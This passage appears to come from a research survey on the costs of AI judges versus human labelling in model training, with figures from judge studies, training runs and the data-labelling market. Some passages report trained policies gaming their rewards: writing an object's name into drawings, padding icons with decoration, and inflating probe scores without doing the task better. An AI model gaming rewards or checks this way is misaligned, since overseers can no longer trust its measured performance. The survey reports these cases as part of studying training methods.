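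The alternatives to reasoning helped less. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points and took 8.16 times as many operations, because the judge had to read all seven before every verdict. That multiple overstates what a developer would pay, since the examples never change and a provider can cache them. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 6 points for 1.4 times the judge's operations, not counting the computation Sonnet used to write it. Combining several verdicts without reasoning tripled the operations and added less than a point.

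The 4-billion-parameter judge got 95.3 per cent of safety pairs right with a written rubric, compared with 87.7 per cent with reasoning, and it used fewer operations with the rubric. The rubrics spelled out what a good refusal contains and penalised refusing harmless requests. A judge can't work out such a policy by reasoning alone. But someone has to write the rubrics, and Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate ones for each part of the benchmark. The judge also has to be capable enough to apply them. A 0.6-billion-parameter model did worse on safety with the rubric (44.0 per cent) than without it (47.8 per cent).

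The same results show roughly how far reasoning can make up for a judge's smaller size. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters scored 77.9 per cent on average with reasoning, close to the 79.1 per cent that a 4-billion-parameter judge scored without it. If both read prompts of the same length, the smaller judge needed about three quarters as many operations as the larger one. But the smallest model scored below 50 per cent on hard chat and safety pairs with or without reasoning.

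### Choosing when to reason

On 93 per cent of ordinary chat pairs, the 4-billion-parameter judge was right both with and without reasoning, so most of its reasoning tokens there did not improve its accuracy. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across three benchmarks and Qwen3 judges of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes made the verdicts worse.

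The examples suggest that reasoning helps a judge compare two solutions to a mathematics problem because checking the intermediate steps takes written work. Reasoning adds little when the better answer is obvious or depends on a fact that the judge either knows or doesn't, and it can lead the judge to bring in irrelevant considerations.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a router, a small network that reads a numerical summary of the prompt and both answers and decides whether the judge should reason. The router learns to

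maximise average accuracy, subject to average cost ≤ C,

where a cost of 1 means never reasoning. In effect, training puts a price on tokens, and the router chooses reasoning when the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the extra tokens. The price rises when the router overspends and drops towards zero when the budget is loose. If reasoning costs five times as much as a short verdict and the budget is 2, the router can afford it for a quarter of the pairs (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2).

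The full method, called RACER, also gives extra weight during training to examples with poor accuracy or high compute use, in case later pairs are harder than the training pairs. On data like its training data, it matched the accuracy of constant reasoning with about half the compute. Zhang and colleagues varied the budget for the 4-billion-parameter judge and found 85.5 per cent accuracy at a budget of 2, 86.7 per cent at 3, and no further gain at 4. In a separate comparison on three benchmarks outside the router's training data, the same judge averaged 85.8 per cent at a budget of 4, about a point more than with the best competing router.

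These budgets cover only the judge's tokens. The router's numerical summary comes from a separate 4-billion-parameter model that has to process every prompt and both answers. If the judge is the same size, this roughly doubles the compute used to process the input. Training the router also took 40,000 pairs with known preferences, which Zhang and colleagues took from public datasets. At $0.67 each, new human labels for that many pairs would cost $26,800. To recover that cost, a developer would have to label a very large dataset with an expensive judge.

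### Why the same reasoning has several prices

Jayarao and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 1.5 to 2.5 times as many operations when it reasoned as when it gave a short verdict. Zhang and colleagues report that the same model generated 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens when it reasoned, depending on the dataset. The prompts and datasets differ, but much of the gap arises because the operation count includes reading the prompt, while the token count covers generation.

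Suppose the judge reads 1,000 tokens and writes either a 200-token verdict or 1,200 tokens of reasoning and verdict. At the prices used earlier for a cheap model ($0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens), the three measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Short verdict | With reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, 4-billion-parameter model | 9.6 trillion | 17.6 trillion | 1.8 |
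| Bill from a provider | $0.0002 | $0.0007 | 3.5 |
| Output tokens | 200 | 1,200 | 6 |

The operation count gives the lowest ratio because the judge reads the same 1,000 tokens in both cases. The bill gives a higher ratio because providers charge five times as much for output as for input in this example. Anyone comparing studies of reasoning judges needs to know which of the three ratios each study uses. The bill is the relevant measure for a developer who rents the judge, and by that measure the reasoning in the Qwen3 study would look roughly half as cost-effective.

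*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found that running open-weight models on an owned server cost 2 to 26 times less per token than using a provider, depending on the model. The researchers divided the five-year cost of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips by the number of tokens it could process in that time. The models answered benchmark questions instead of judging answers, but a token costs the same either way.

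The ranking of models by price changed too. Through a provider, Qwen3.5-397B cost $3.60 per million tokens and Qwen3-32B cost $0.52. On the server, the larger model cost less, $0.14 compared with $0.20, because it uses only 17 billion of its parameters on each token. A developer with enough chips may therefore pay nothing extra for a larger judge.

The figures hold only if the server is always busy. If it were busy only a tenth of the time, each token would cost ten times as much, and renting Qwen3-32B would be cheaper than running it. Wani and colleagues work for Lenovo, which sells this kind of server.

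### Grading mathematical proofs

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) provides the clearest test of price against accuracy. Grayzel had several models grade attempted solutions to Olympiad problems. Human experts had already graded the same attempts. Each model saw the problem, a correct reference solution and the attempt, and Grayzel counted how often the model and the expert agreed on whether the attempt passed. The table shows the results for 200 attempts, averaged over four runs where Grayzel repeated the test.

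| Judge | Agreement on pass or fail | Average of four runs | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, highest effort | 87.5% | 85.1% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 88.1% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default effort | 84.0% | | $7.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 84.0% | | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 81.0% | $0.71 |
| Failing every attempt | 71.5% | | $0 |

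GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, did as well as Claude Opus 4.7 for about a hundredth of the price. The sample is too small to say which of the top models is best, and with 1,000 attempts DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved ahead of GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma-4-31B was the worst of the three cheap judges on the first set of proofs but the best on a second set, so one benchmark isn't enough to choose a judge. After a correction for chance, the cheap judges' overall agreement with the experts was about the same on both sets. Grayzel didn't run the expensive judges on the second set.

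High effort made Gemini generate about 10,400 reasoning tokens per proof instead of 2,400. This quadrupled the cost and changed ten of the 200 verdicts, five for the better and five for the worse. GPT-OSS-120B gained more from longer reasoning. On a separate sample of 200, going from minimal to the highest effort raised its agreement from 72 to 84 per cent. Its score at minimal effort was barely better than the 68.5 per cent it would have scored by failing every attempt.

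Grayzel concludes that the value of reasoning depends on the model. But the models also started from different amounts of reasoning. Gemini already wrote 2,400 tokens at its default setting, so both results would fit a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Wani and colleagues saw the same flattening when models solved problems themselves. Raising DeepSeek V4 Pro from high to maximum effort even lowered its score on a set of science questions by 1.7 points.

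These results probably depend heavily on the reference solution, which lets the judge mainly compare two arguments instead of having to find the flaw alone. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without a reference solution were about 10 per cent less accurate than expensive ones without it. Preference labels for open-ended answers usually come without a reference, so a developer can't assume that a cheap judge would do as well on them. The frontier models also matched the experts' ranking of the attempts slightly better on this sample, which matters if the developer wants a score instead of a pass or fail.

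### What repeated verdicts can't fix

Grayzel also ran the same judge several times and combined the verdicts. Taking the majority of three runs of GPT-OSS-120B gave 84.7 per cent agreement, no better than a single run. Passing an attempt only if all three runs passed it gave 88.8 per cent. The stricter rule helped because it countered the model's tendency to be too lenient, which a majority vote did not correct.

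Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, explain why votes level off. They had models generate 128 solutions to each of a set of mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, score their own solutions repeatedly, and pick the one with the best average. The measure of error is how often a wrong solution outranks a right one. If this happens with probability p for a given pair, then

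p = p² + p(1 − p).

The p² term is the squared bias, and p(1 − p) is the variance, which measures how much the ranking changes from one attempt to the next. If the judge ranks a pair wrongly nine times in ten (p = 0.9), the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is only 0.09, so most of the error comes from bias.

More scoring mostly reduced the variance. Going from 10 to 20 rounds cut the variance by 19 to 28 per cent but changed the squared bias by at most 8 per cent. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66 to 87 per cent of the remaining error. The accuracy of the chosen solution levelled off about 14 points below what a perfect judge would have achieved by choosing from the same solutions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, as the judge, accuracy levelled off 9 points short on a set of command-line tasks.

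A made-up example shows how this applies to preference labels. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 70 per cent of the time on four fifths of the pairs, but only 30 per cent of the time on the rest. A single verdict is right 62 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine independent verdicts is right 74 per cent of the time. The majority can't get past 80 per cent however many verdicts are added, because on the last fifth of the pairs more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The (2a − 1)² formula therefore can't measure what repeated verdicts are worth. It counts each one as new evidence, but after the first few they mostly repeat the same mistake.

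Changing the judge's input can help when repeated scoring doesn't. One problem was to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, and a wrong solution assumed that all three were greater than 1. The judge gave this solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts when scoring it alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 when scoring it in random groups of four, because other solutions in the group could expose the assumption. Scoring in groups of four also takes a quarter as many calls. However, groups of eight increased the bias on coding problems.

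Using GPT-OSS-20B instead of Qwen3.5-4B to score Qwen3.5-4B's solutions also raised the accuracy of the chosen solution, from 67.6 to 75.0 per cent on mathematics and from 57.0 to 71.6 per cent on coding. GPT-OSS-20B cost less per token than Qwen3.5-4B, although it also reasoned before giving its verdicts.

A developer can also train a judge so that repeated verdicts are more useful. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), by Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek, describes a reward model that writes its own principles for each prompt, criticises the answers against them and then gives scores. Because each sample may apply different principles, combining samples adds more information than combining 16 versions of the same short explanation. The researchers add up the scores and use a second model to filter out poor samples. They found that accuracy rose with the number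 of samples, and that extra sampling could help more than using a larger model. Each sample still adds to the cost, and adding up the scores would not remove a fault that all the samples share.

### Measured lengths and the break-even length

These experiments show how many tokens real judges use to reason, which can be compared with the break-even length. At $0.67 per human label, the break-even length was about 1.3 million output tokens for a cheap model at $0.50 per million and 16,750 for a frontier model at $40 per million. The table applies both prices to the lengths measured above, for a pair judged in both orders, and excludes the cost of input.

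| Output tokens per verdict | Cheap model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 61 (PaLM 2's explanations) | $0.0001 | $0.005 |
| 2,400 (Gemini, default effort) | $0.002 | $0.19 |
| 10,400 (Gemini, high effort) | $0.01 | $0.83 |

At any of these lengths, a label from a cheap judge costs far less than a human label, so a developer may as well let the judge reason whenever reasoning helps at all. With a frontier judge, going from 2,400 to 10,400 tokens raises the price of a label from less than a third of the human price to more than the human price. Agreement did not improve in the one experiment that measured this increase.

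For proofs, however, model judges should be compared with experts rather than crowdworkers. If an expert charged $20 to grade a proof, Claude Opus 4.7 would cost less than a hundredth as much, at $0.16, and GPT-OSS-120B less than a ten-thousandth. The choice between judges should then depend on their accuracy, because even the most expensive one would save nearly all of the expert's fee.

### Agreement and training value

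Most of these experiments measured only agreement with a reference verdict and did not train a policy on the resulting labels. Lee and colleagues did, and found that labels that agree less with people can train a policy about equally well. Labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people 15 percentage points less often than those from PaLM 2 Large. The policies trained on the two sets of labels won 68 and 71 per cent of comparisons against the baseline, or 59 per cent each after adjusting for length.

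A much smaller difference in agreement seemed to matter more in another of their tests. Switching from a simple prompt to a detailed one with an explanation raised agreement by 1.9 points, and the win rate over the baseline rose from 63 to 67 per cent. The same detailed prompt had a win rate of 71 per cent in the main test, so gaps of three or four points between policies may be mostly noise. Neither result supports a rule for predicting how much a policy will improve from a given gain in agreement. In the hate-speech study, reasoning also raised agreement slightly but did not improve the trained classifiers on average.

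Part of the explanation may be that the Extra-Small judge's position errors largely cancel when it judges each pair in both orders. A bias towards longer answers doesn't cancel, and it doesn't show in an average score. When Jayarao and colleagues made the worse answer in each pair longer, the 4-billion-parameter judge's consistency score was only 74 per cent without reasoning and 83 per cent with it. On a benchmark, such a bias lowers a judge's accuracy only on the pairs where the worse answer is longer, but in reinforcement learning it can affect every rollout.

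## Cost records from training runs that call a judge throughout

When a judge scores every rollout, a single run can require hundreds of thousands of calls. Several groups that trained models this way in 2026 published enough detail to estimate what the judging cost. They trained agents that do research, use tools or operate a computer, and models that solve mathematics problems or draw pictures. None of these runs trained a model to be safe or to follow written principles, so their figures need some adjustment before they are much use for estimating the cost of alignment training.

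The record of a single run can show how many calls the developer made to the judge, how long they took and what delayed training. Finding out whether fewer calls or a cheaper judge would have trained an equally good model requires a second run with everything else unchanged.

### A research agent and 412,000 judge calls

In *RubricEM*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research a question online and write a long report with citations. Such reports have no single correct answer to check against, so a judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored every attempt on its plan, searches, review of the evidence and final report.

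Each training step used 32 questions and eight rollouts per question, or 256 rollouts. For each question, the judge first compared all eight rollouts and wrote criteria that separated the better ones from the worse. It then scored each rollout in a separate call, usually on 8 to 15 criteria, with a short reason for every score. A step therefore took 32 + 256 = 288 calls, and the run lasted 1,432 steps:

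288 × 1,432 = 412,416 calls.

This leaves out retries and the calls that scored the model's notes on its past attempts, which it could consult in later ones.

Li and colleagues report the cost of judging only relative to an earlier project, but they give token prices of $0.50 per million for input and $3 per million for output. Converting these to a cost per call requires assuming a rollout length. The settings allowed up to 18,432 tokens per rollout. If the average was 15,000, and each call added 1,000 tokens of instructions and criteria and produced 1,000 tokens of output, scoring a rollout costs $0.011. Writing criteria costs more, $0.064, because the judge has to read eight rollouts. The table also includes the cost of the chips, at the $3.39 an hour used earlier.

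| Item | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for reinforcement learning | 10,368 H100-hours | $35,100 |
| Scoring rollouts | 366,592 calls | $4,000 |
| Writing criteria | 45,824 calls | $2,900 |

On these assumptions, the judge cost about $6,900, a sixth of the total. Rollouts half as long would reduce the judge's cost to $4,200, while 5,000 reasoning tokens in every call would add $6,200. The total excludes web search fees.

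Limits on how fast the researchers could call outside services also slowed the run, so after a week they cut it from 32 H100s to 16. The judge may not have been the main cause. Each rollout could make up to ten searches, so a step could involve 2,560 searches but only 288 judge calls, and one of the two search tools also ran on a Gemini model. Judging took about five minutes per step, partly in parallel with other work, and steps averaged 20 minutes overall.

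Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned to imitate 10,744 demonstrations from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. These cost an estimated $369, not counting searches and rejected attempts. The demonstrations raised the model's average score on four research benchmarks from 33.9 to 49.2, and reinforcement learning raised it to 55.5. Most of the improvement came from the cheap stage, as one would expect from Sharma and colleagues' argument for demonstrations. But reinforcement learning took the model past Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 53.9, and imitation alone would probably not have done that.

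The main run's cost also leaves out the experiments around it. To find out which parts of their method helped, Li and colleagues ran four shorter versions of 600 steps each, with each version taking about eight days on 16 H100s. Together these took about 12,300 GPU-hours, more than the main run. If every version made 288 judge calls per step, they added 691,000 calls, or roughly $11,600 at the same price per call. With one-off labelling, a developer could have used one set of labels for all four.

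### People in the same loop

At $1 each, 412,416 human labels would cost about $412,000, or 60 times the estimate for the judge. But $1 per label is far too low for this task. At $15 an hour, it pays for four minutes of work, and a rollout of 15,000 tokens is roughly 11,000 words, which takes about 47 minutes to read. Wages would come to nearly $12 per rollout and $4.3 million for the whole run. Annotators who read only the final reports would cost less, but they couldn't score the planning or the searches.

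Even with unlimited money, a developer would have to wait for people to read. The policy can't learn from a batch until the scores arrive, and the next batch should come from the updated policy. If the developer hired a separate annotator for each of the 256 rollouts, someone would still need about six hours to read all eight attempts at a question and write the criteria, and scoring would take another 47 minutes. At about seven hours per step, the run would last 14 months with people working around the clock, compared with the 20 days it actually took.

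Writing the criteria in advance would reduce the reading time to 47 days, during which 16 idle H100s would cost about $61,000 in rent. Hiring more annotators wouldn't help, because each rollout already has its own reader. This is why human annotation is normally done once rather than throughout training.

### The judge's share of training time

Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* how long each part of a training step took. They trained a small model to suggest approaches to hard mathematics problems, such as drawing a tree diagram of the possible outcomes. A second model with 32 billion parameters, which they left unchanged, used these suggestions to try to solve the problems. The small model earned a reward when its suggestions led to correct answers.

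For every problem, the small model wrote eight lists of suggestions and the larger one made 128 attempts with each list, which produced 1,024 answers and required 1,024 judge calls. A typical step took 413 seconds: about 300 for generating the answers, about 85 for judging them, 18 for writing the suggestions and 10 for updating the small model.

The judge made as many calls as the answering model but took less than a third as long, because it only had to compare a final answer with the known correct one. An instant judge would have shortened the step by only a fifth. The number of judge calls is therefore a poor guide to cost unless the length of the calls is also known.

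Labiad and colleagues also saved chips by using the 32-billion-parameter model as the judge, since a separate judge of similar quality would have needed its own. However, a model may overlook the same mistakes when it grades as when it answers, although the reference answer makes this less likely. A text-matching rule would need almost no compute, but it can reject a correct answer written in a different form.

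In both of these runs, producing a rollout takes a lot of compute, so the judge accounts for a small share of the cost. Training a chatbot to decline harmful requests involves much shorter texts. If the prompt and answer total 500 tokens and the policy has 8 billion parameters, generating the text and training on it costs about $0.0001 to $0.0006. This estimate uses the same rental price and utilisation range as the one for Constitutional AI, and assumes that a training pass takes three times as many operations as a reading pass. A call to a cheap judge with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs $0.0002, which is in the same range. The same call to a frontier judge costs $0.016, at least 25 times as much as the rollout it scores. An expensive judge could therefore account for nearly all of the cost of safety training.

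### Sending the judge less text

RubricEM's judge scored a rollout on all its criteria in one call. DR Tulu, the earlier research agent that RubricEM builds on, used a separate call for each criterion, so its judge reread the same long text each time. Li and colleagues estimate that their judging cost 60 to 70 per cent less than DR Tulu's, even though DR Tulu's scoring model was cheaper per token. At the lengths assumed above, ten separate calls would raise the price of scoring a rollout from $0.011 to $0.083, and of the whole run from $4,000 to about $30,000.

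When a judge scores a whole rollout in a single call, one part can influence the scores for the others. A polished report, for example, might make the judge more generous about the searches behind it. The researchers tested this by hiding the final report and having the judge repeat 2,045 scores for the earlier stages. About 90 per cent stayed the same, and some of the changes may reflect ordinary variation between calls.

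Caching would let a developer keep the separate calls and still avoid most of the extra cost. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, ten calls per rollout cost about $0.02 in total. The rollout has to come first in the prompt and the criterion last, because providers generally reuse only an identical opening. The developer also has to hold the other nine calls until the provider has processed the first. Caching doesn't change the judge's input, so it shouldn't make the verdicts worse. It helps much less when each rollout needs only one call, because the calls then share only their instructions.

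Another way to save is to write the criteria only once. In *RULER*, Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to draw pictures by writing code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six criteria for each instruction from the instruction's text alone. A separate judge that can read images then applied these criteria to every picture during training.

The RubricEM dataset held about 4,900 questions, so each came up about nine times, and the judge looked for new criteria every time. If a frontier model had instead written the criteria once per question, from the question alone, using 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, the cost would have been about $235 instead of $2,900. The frontier model costs far more per token, but it wouldn't have to read any rollouts.

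With fixed criteria, a judge can't adapt to tricks that the policy discovers during training. RubricEM's judge could add criteria for new faults and drop criteria on which all the rollouts scored alike. Ran and colleagues' criteria were fixed, and when they tried a stricter set, the policy learned to write the name of the requested object into the picture, even though one criterion penalised exactly that. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5-mini rated the finished illustrations 0.54 on average, compared with 0.69 for those produced after training on the standard criteria.

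A developer could save more by using the same criteria for every instruction. In Ran and colleagues' experiments, this lowered the average rating from 0.69 to 0.66 for illustrations and from 0.68 to 0.59 for icons. The ratings used a general set of criteria, which should have favoured the policy trained on general criteria, so the advantage of criteria tailored to each instruction may be larger than these differences.

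The researchers also tried training without a judge, rewarding the policy with three small automatic measures of image quality that cost very little to run. On icons, the policy's score on the measure of visual appeal rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but GPT-5-mini's rating fell from 0.40 to 0.26. The policy had learned to cover its drawings with overlapping strokes and repeated decoration. The average drawing grew from about 300 tokens to 6,300, and generating the extra code probably used up some of the money saved on the judge.

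### Smaller judges, reward models and probes

A developer can also train a small model to imitate an expensive judge. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that operate a computer, where the judge must determine from a series of screenshots whether the agent completed its task. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash judged attempts at 10,905 tasks, and a 9-billion-parameter model learned from their work. The researchers needed human labels for only about 20 attempts, which they used to tune the instructions for the larger models.

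They then tested the small judge on 278 attempts that people had also judged. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. Both misses and false alarms lower the score.

| Judge | Whole attempt | Finding wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 82.2 | |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 77.9 | |
| Larger DeepSeek and Gemini models | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| Small trained judge | 74.2 | 38.0 |

The small judge was almost as good as the larger models at deciding whether an attempt had succeeded, but clearly worse at finding the steps that went wrong. Its lower accuracy would therefore matter more to a developer who rewards individual steps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was the best automated judge of whole attempts, but it cost roughly a hundred times as much.

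In reinforcement learning, Wan and colleagues compared the small judge with programs that check the outcome. Agents trained with the judge completed 29.8 per cent of new tasks, compared with 26.5 per cent for those trained with the programs. Each test had only 12 to 24 tasks, but the average gap was nearly three times its standard error. The programs cost almost nothing to run, but someone has to write one for each application and repair it when the application changes. For this kind of agent, a judge therefore replaces mostly programming work.

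A reward model is cheaper still because it doesn't generate text. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that read 16,000 tokens for every rollout in the RubricEM run would take 65 to 521 GPU-hours, under the same utilisation assumptions and excluding attention compute. That is about $220 to $1,770, compared with $6,900 for the judge, but the developer must also pay for labels and for training the reward model. An ordinary reward model also can't apply criteria that the judge writes during the run, and it becomes stale as the policy changes, which may be why Lee and colleagues' raters preferred the in-loop policy.

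*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe instead of a separate model. A probe is a small statistical formula that makes predictions from a language model's activations, the internal values the model computes whenever it generates text. Here the probe predicts whether an agent's latest step was correct. Since the policy has already computed the activations, the probe adds only about 0.2 milliseconds per step, compared with about 500 for a call to GPT-4o-mini.

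For a large run with 0.77 million reward computations, Kim and colleagues project 2.5 minutes for the probe and 107 GPU-hours for the judge. The judge figure is misleading because it is 0.77 million calls multiplied by half a second, which is the waiting time if the calls run one after another. A rented judge uses none of the developer's own chips, and with 256 calls at a time, as in the RubricEM run, the wait would be about 25 minutes. If each call used 2,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, the total would be about $170 at the low prices of November 2026. The probe is still much cheaper and faster, but most developers could also afford the judge.

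In the smaller runs that the researchers carried out, the two rewards gave similar results. Agents trained with the probe succeeded on 24.9 per cent of tasks in one benchmark and 45.0 per cent in another, compared with 23.9 and 42.0 per cent for those trained with the judge. The probe's lead could be due to chance, since there were only three runs each and the standard deviation between runs was about four percentage points on the first benchmark and nearly three on the second.

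The main weakness of a simple probe is that activations seem to reflect whether a step fits the text before it, which isn't the same as being correct. When an agent had already made a mistake, simple probes tended to score a step that continued the mistake above one that corrected it. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by adding measurements of which earlier tokens the model attended to.

The policy can also learn to produce activations that score well without doing the task any better. When the researchers let the policy change faster, its rewards hit their limits within 100 training steps and its success on the tasks dropped sharply. They avoided this by training very slowly for only 500 steps, but slow training might not be enough to prevent it in a longer run.

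Fitting the probe for the larger benchmark took 1,600 labelled trajectories, and the labels came partly from known solutions to the tasks. A probe for harmlessness or honesty would usually need labels from people or a judge instead. The developer would then need to have a dataset labelled once, though perhaps a much smaller one than a reward model needs.

### Judging before the rollout ends

Wan and colleagues also reduced the time that training spends waiting for the judge. After an agent clicks on something, the computer takes a moment to respond, and the chips that run the policy are idle. The judge uses these pauses to describe each screenshot and identify what the agent clicked on, so only the final verdict is left when the attempt ends.

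This shortened an average round of interaction from 58.5 seconds to 48.8, a drop of 17 per cent. Within each round, the time not used by the agent or the computer fell from 18.3 seconds to 7.9. The judge still processes the same text, so a developer who rents it by the token pays the same for it but saves money by using the training chips for fewer hours.

The method needs pauses during the rollout and a judging task that can start before the outcome is known. It suits chatbot answers poorly, because the model writes each answer in one go and a judge can rarely assess half of one. A developer can still overlap work between batches. Li and colleagues trained on each set of notes their agent wrote about its past attempts one step late, while the next rollouts were already under way. The drawback is that the model learns from text written by a slightly older version of itself.

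## Market data on human labelling and the price of compute

Records of individual training runs show what one project cost at one time. Industry-wide figures can indicate whether prices are rising or falling, but they are much less detailed because data firms and AI developers rarely publish what their contracts cover.

### Labelling revenue and training compute in 2024

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that human data cost about 3.1 times as much in 2024 as the compute for training leading models. They added up the estimated revenues of labelling firms, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the total with the combined reported costs of training models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

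The revenue figure covers everything these firms sold, not only preference labels. The compute figure covers only the final training run of each model and leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. Both choices raise the ratio of revenue to compute.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of Zhu and Kang's ratio. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the company spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025. The remaining $5.32 billion covered salaries, sales and everything else, so human data cost at most 73 per cent as much as compute. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says about a quarter of the compute served customers. If that share was the same in 2025, compute for research and training cost about $5.5 billion, still more than all non-compute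 expenses. The ratio may be right for final training runs, but it is a poor guide to a developer's whole budget.

They also report that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024 while compute costs grew 1.3-fold, and attribute most of the growth in data costs to Mercor. But Mercor was tiny in 2024 and Scale AI's revenue was about $870 million, so Mercor could hardly have multiplied the industry's total by 88. The figure is probably an average of the firms' separate growth rates, which one very small firm can dominate.

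Zhu and Kang add two cases in which the developers published their training costs and the amount of data they used. These are MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, and SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries. The last row of the table gives the price per item at which data and compute would cost the same.

| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $500,000 | $360 |
| Training items | 140,000 | 600 |
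| Data cost at $100 per item | $14 million | $60,000 |
| Data cost divided by compute cost | 28 | 167 |
| Price per item at which the two are equal | $3.57 | $0.60 |

The $100 per item is an assumed price for human labelling, although another model could have labelled MiniMax-M1's data. Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 per item, data would cost about 3 times as much as compute for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. At the $0.67 used earlier for a crowdworker's label, however, MiniMax-M1's data would cost $94,000, about a fifth as much as its compute, and SkyRL-SQL's would cost $402, slightly more than its compute. Both datasets consist of problems with answers that a program can check. Writing such a problem can take an expert much longer than choosing between two chatbot answers, so neither case is good evidence about the cost of preference labels.

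### What data firms sell in 2026

Mercor pays doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to set problems for AI models and grade the answers. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, reported gross sales of $250 million for its latest month in November 2026, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. The company advertises an annual figure of $3 billion, which is twelve times that month's sales. Its actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to a report by The Information cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91 per cent of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

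A data firm's gross revenue can be several times what it keeps. Micro1, a competitor of Mercor, has gross revenue of about $500 million a year but net revenue of only $150 million to $200 million, according to Inc. Russia, which cites TechCrunch. Some of that revenue comes from data that models generate, such as automatic descriptions of videos, and Micro1 can sell the same dataset to several customers. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, a comparison that leaves out contractors. Part of what a developer pays for "human" data may therefore pay for compute.

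Estimates of the size of the whole market differ widely. Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, told WIRED that AI developers, robotics companies and other businesses pay $40 billion to $50 billion a year for data. WIRED could not verify this, according to Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026). His figure covers much more than labelling. For example, data brokers offer companies $350,000 to $1.8 million for copies of their emails, documents and internal messages. Inc. Russia reports that the research firm Gartner estimates spending on AI data will grow from less than $1 billion in 2025 to almost $6.5 billion in 2027. The 2025 figure looks too low unless Gartner counts only some kinds of data, because Scale AI's revenue alone was close to $1 billion in 2024.

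Recent revenue figures for five well-known data-labelling firms add up to at least $7.5 billion a year: $3 billion for Mercor, $2 billion for Scale AI (its own forecast for 2025), a little over $1 billion each for Surge AI and Handshake, and $0.5 billion for Micro1. The sum is rough because the figures cover different years and count revenue in different ways. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. That is about five times what all the customers of these five firms spend on data.

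Compute spending also seems to be growing faster than spending on human labelling. Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year since 2023, while Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70 per cent higher than a year earlier. Mercor's growth has since sped up, with annualised revenue rising from $2 billion in June to $3 billion in November, but even at that pace its revenue would grow only about 2.6-fold in a year.

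None of these totals lists preference labels separately. The closest figure may be for Arena, which asks users to compare two models' answers. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that Arena reached about $100 million in annual revenue within eight months of starting to sell these tests to businesses. That is a thirtieth of Mercor's gross sales, and the businesses are paying to test models, not to train them.

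### Contract sizes and expert pay

In a lecture, Lambert puts a typical human-data contract with several batches at about $500,000, though in his textbook he calls this a smaller contract and says that larger ones vary a great deal. At his estimate of $1 to $10 per label, $500,000 would buy 50,000 to 500,000 preference labels, but some of those in the early batches would be unusable. Vendors often discount early batches to attract customers, so the first invoice can be a poor guide to later prices.

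The largest buyers spend much more. Mercor has just over 100 customers and an annual sales rate of $3 billion, an average of nearly $30 million per customer, or about sixty times the size of Lambert's smaller contracts. A few large developers probably account for most of those sales.

Pay depends heavily on expertise. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives these hourly rates from Mercor's own pages:

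| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12 to $25 |
| Average AI trainer | $31 |
| Lawyers | $60 to $150 |
| Average contractor at Mercor | $111 |
| Doctors | $110 to $250 |

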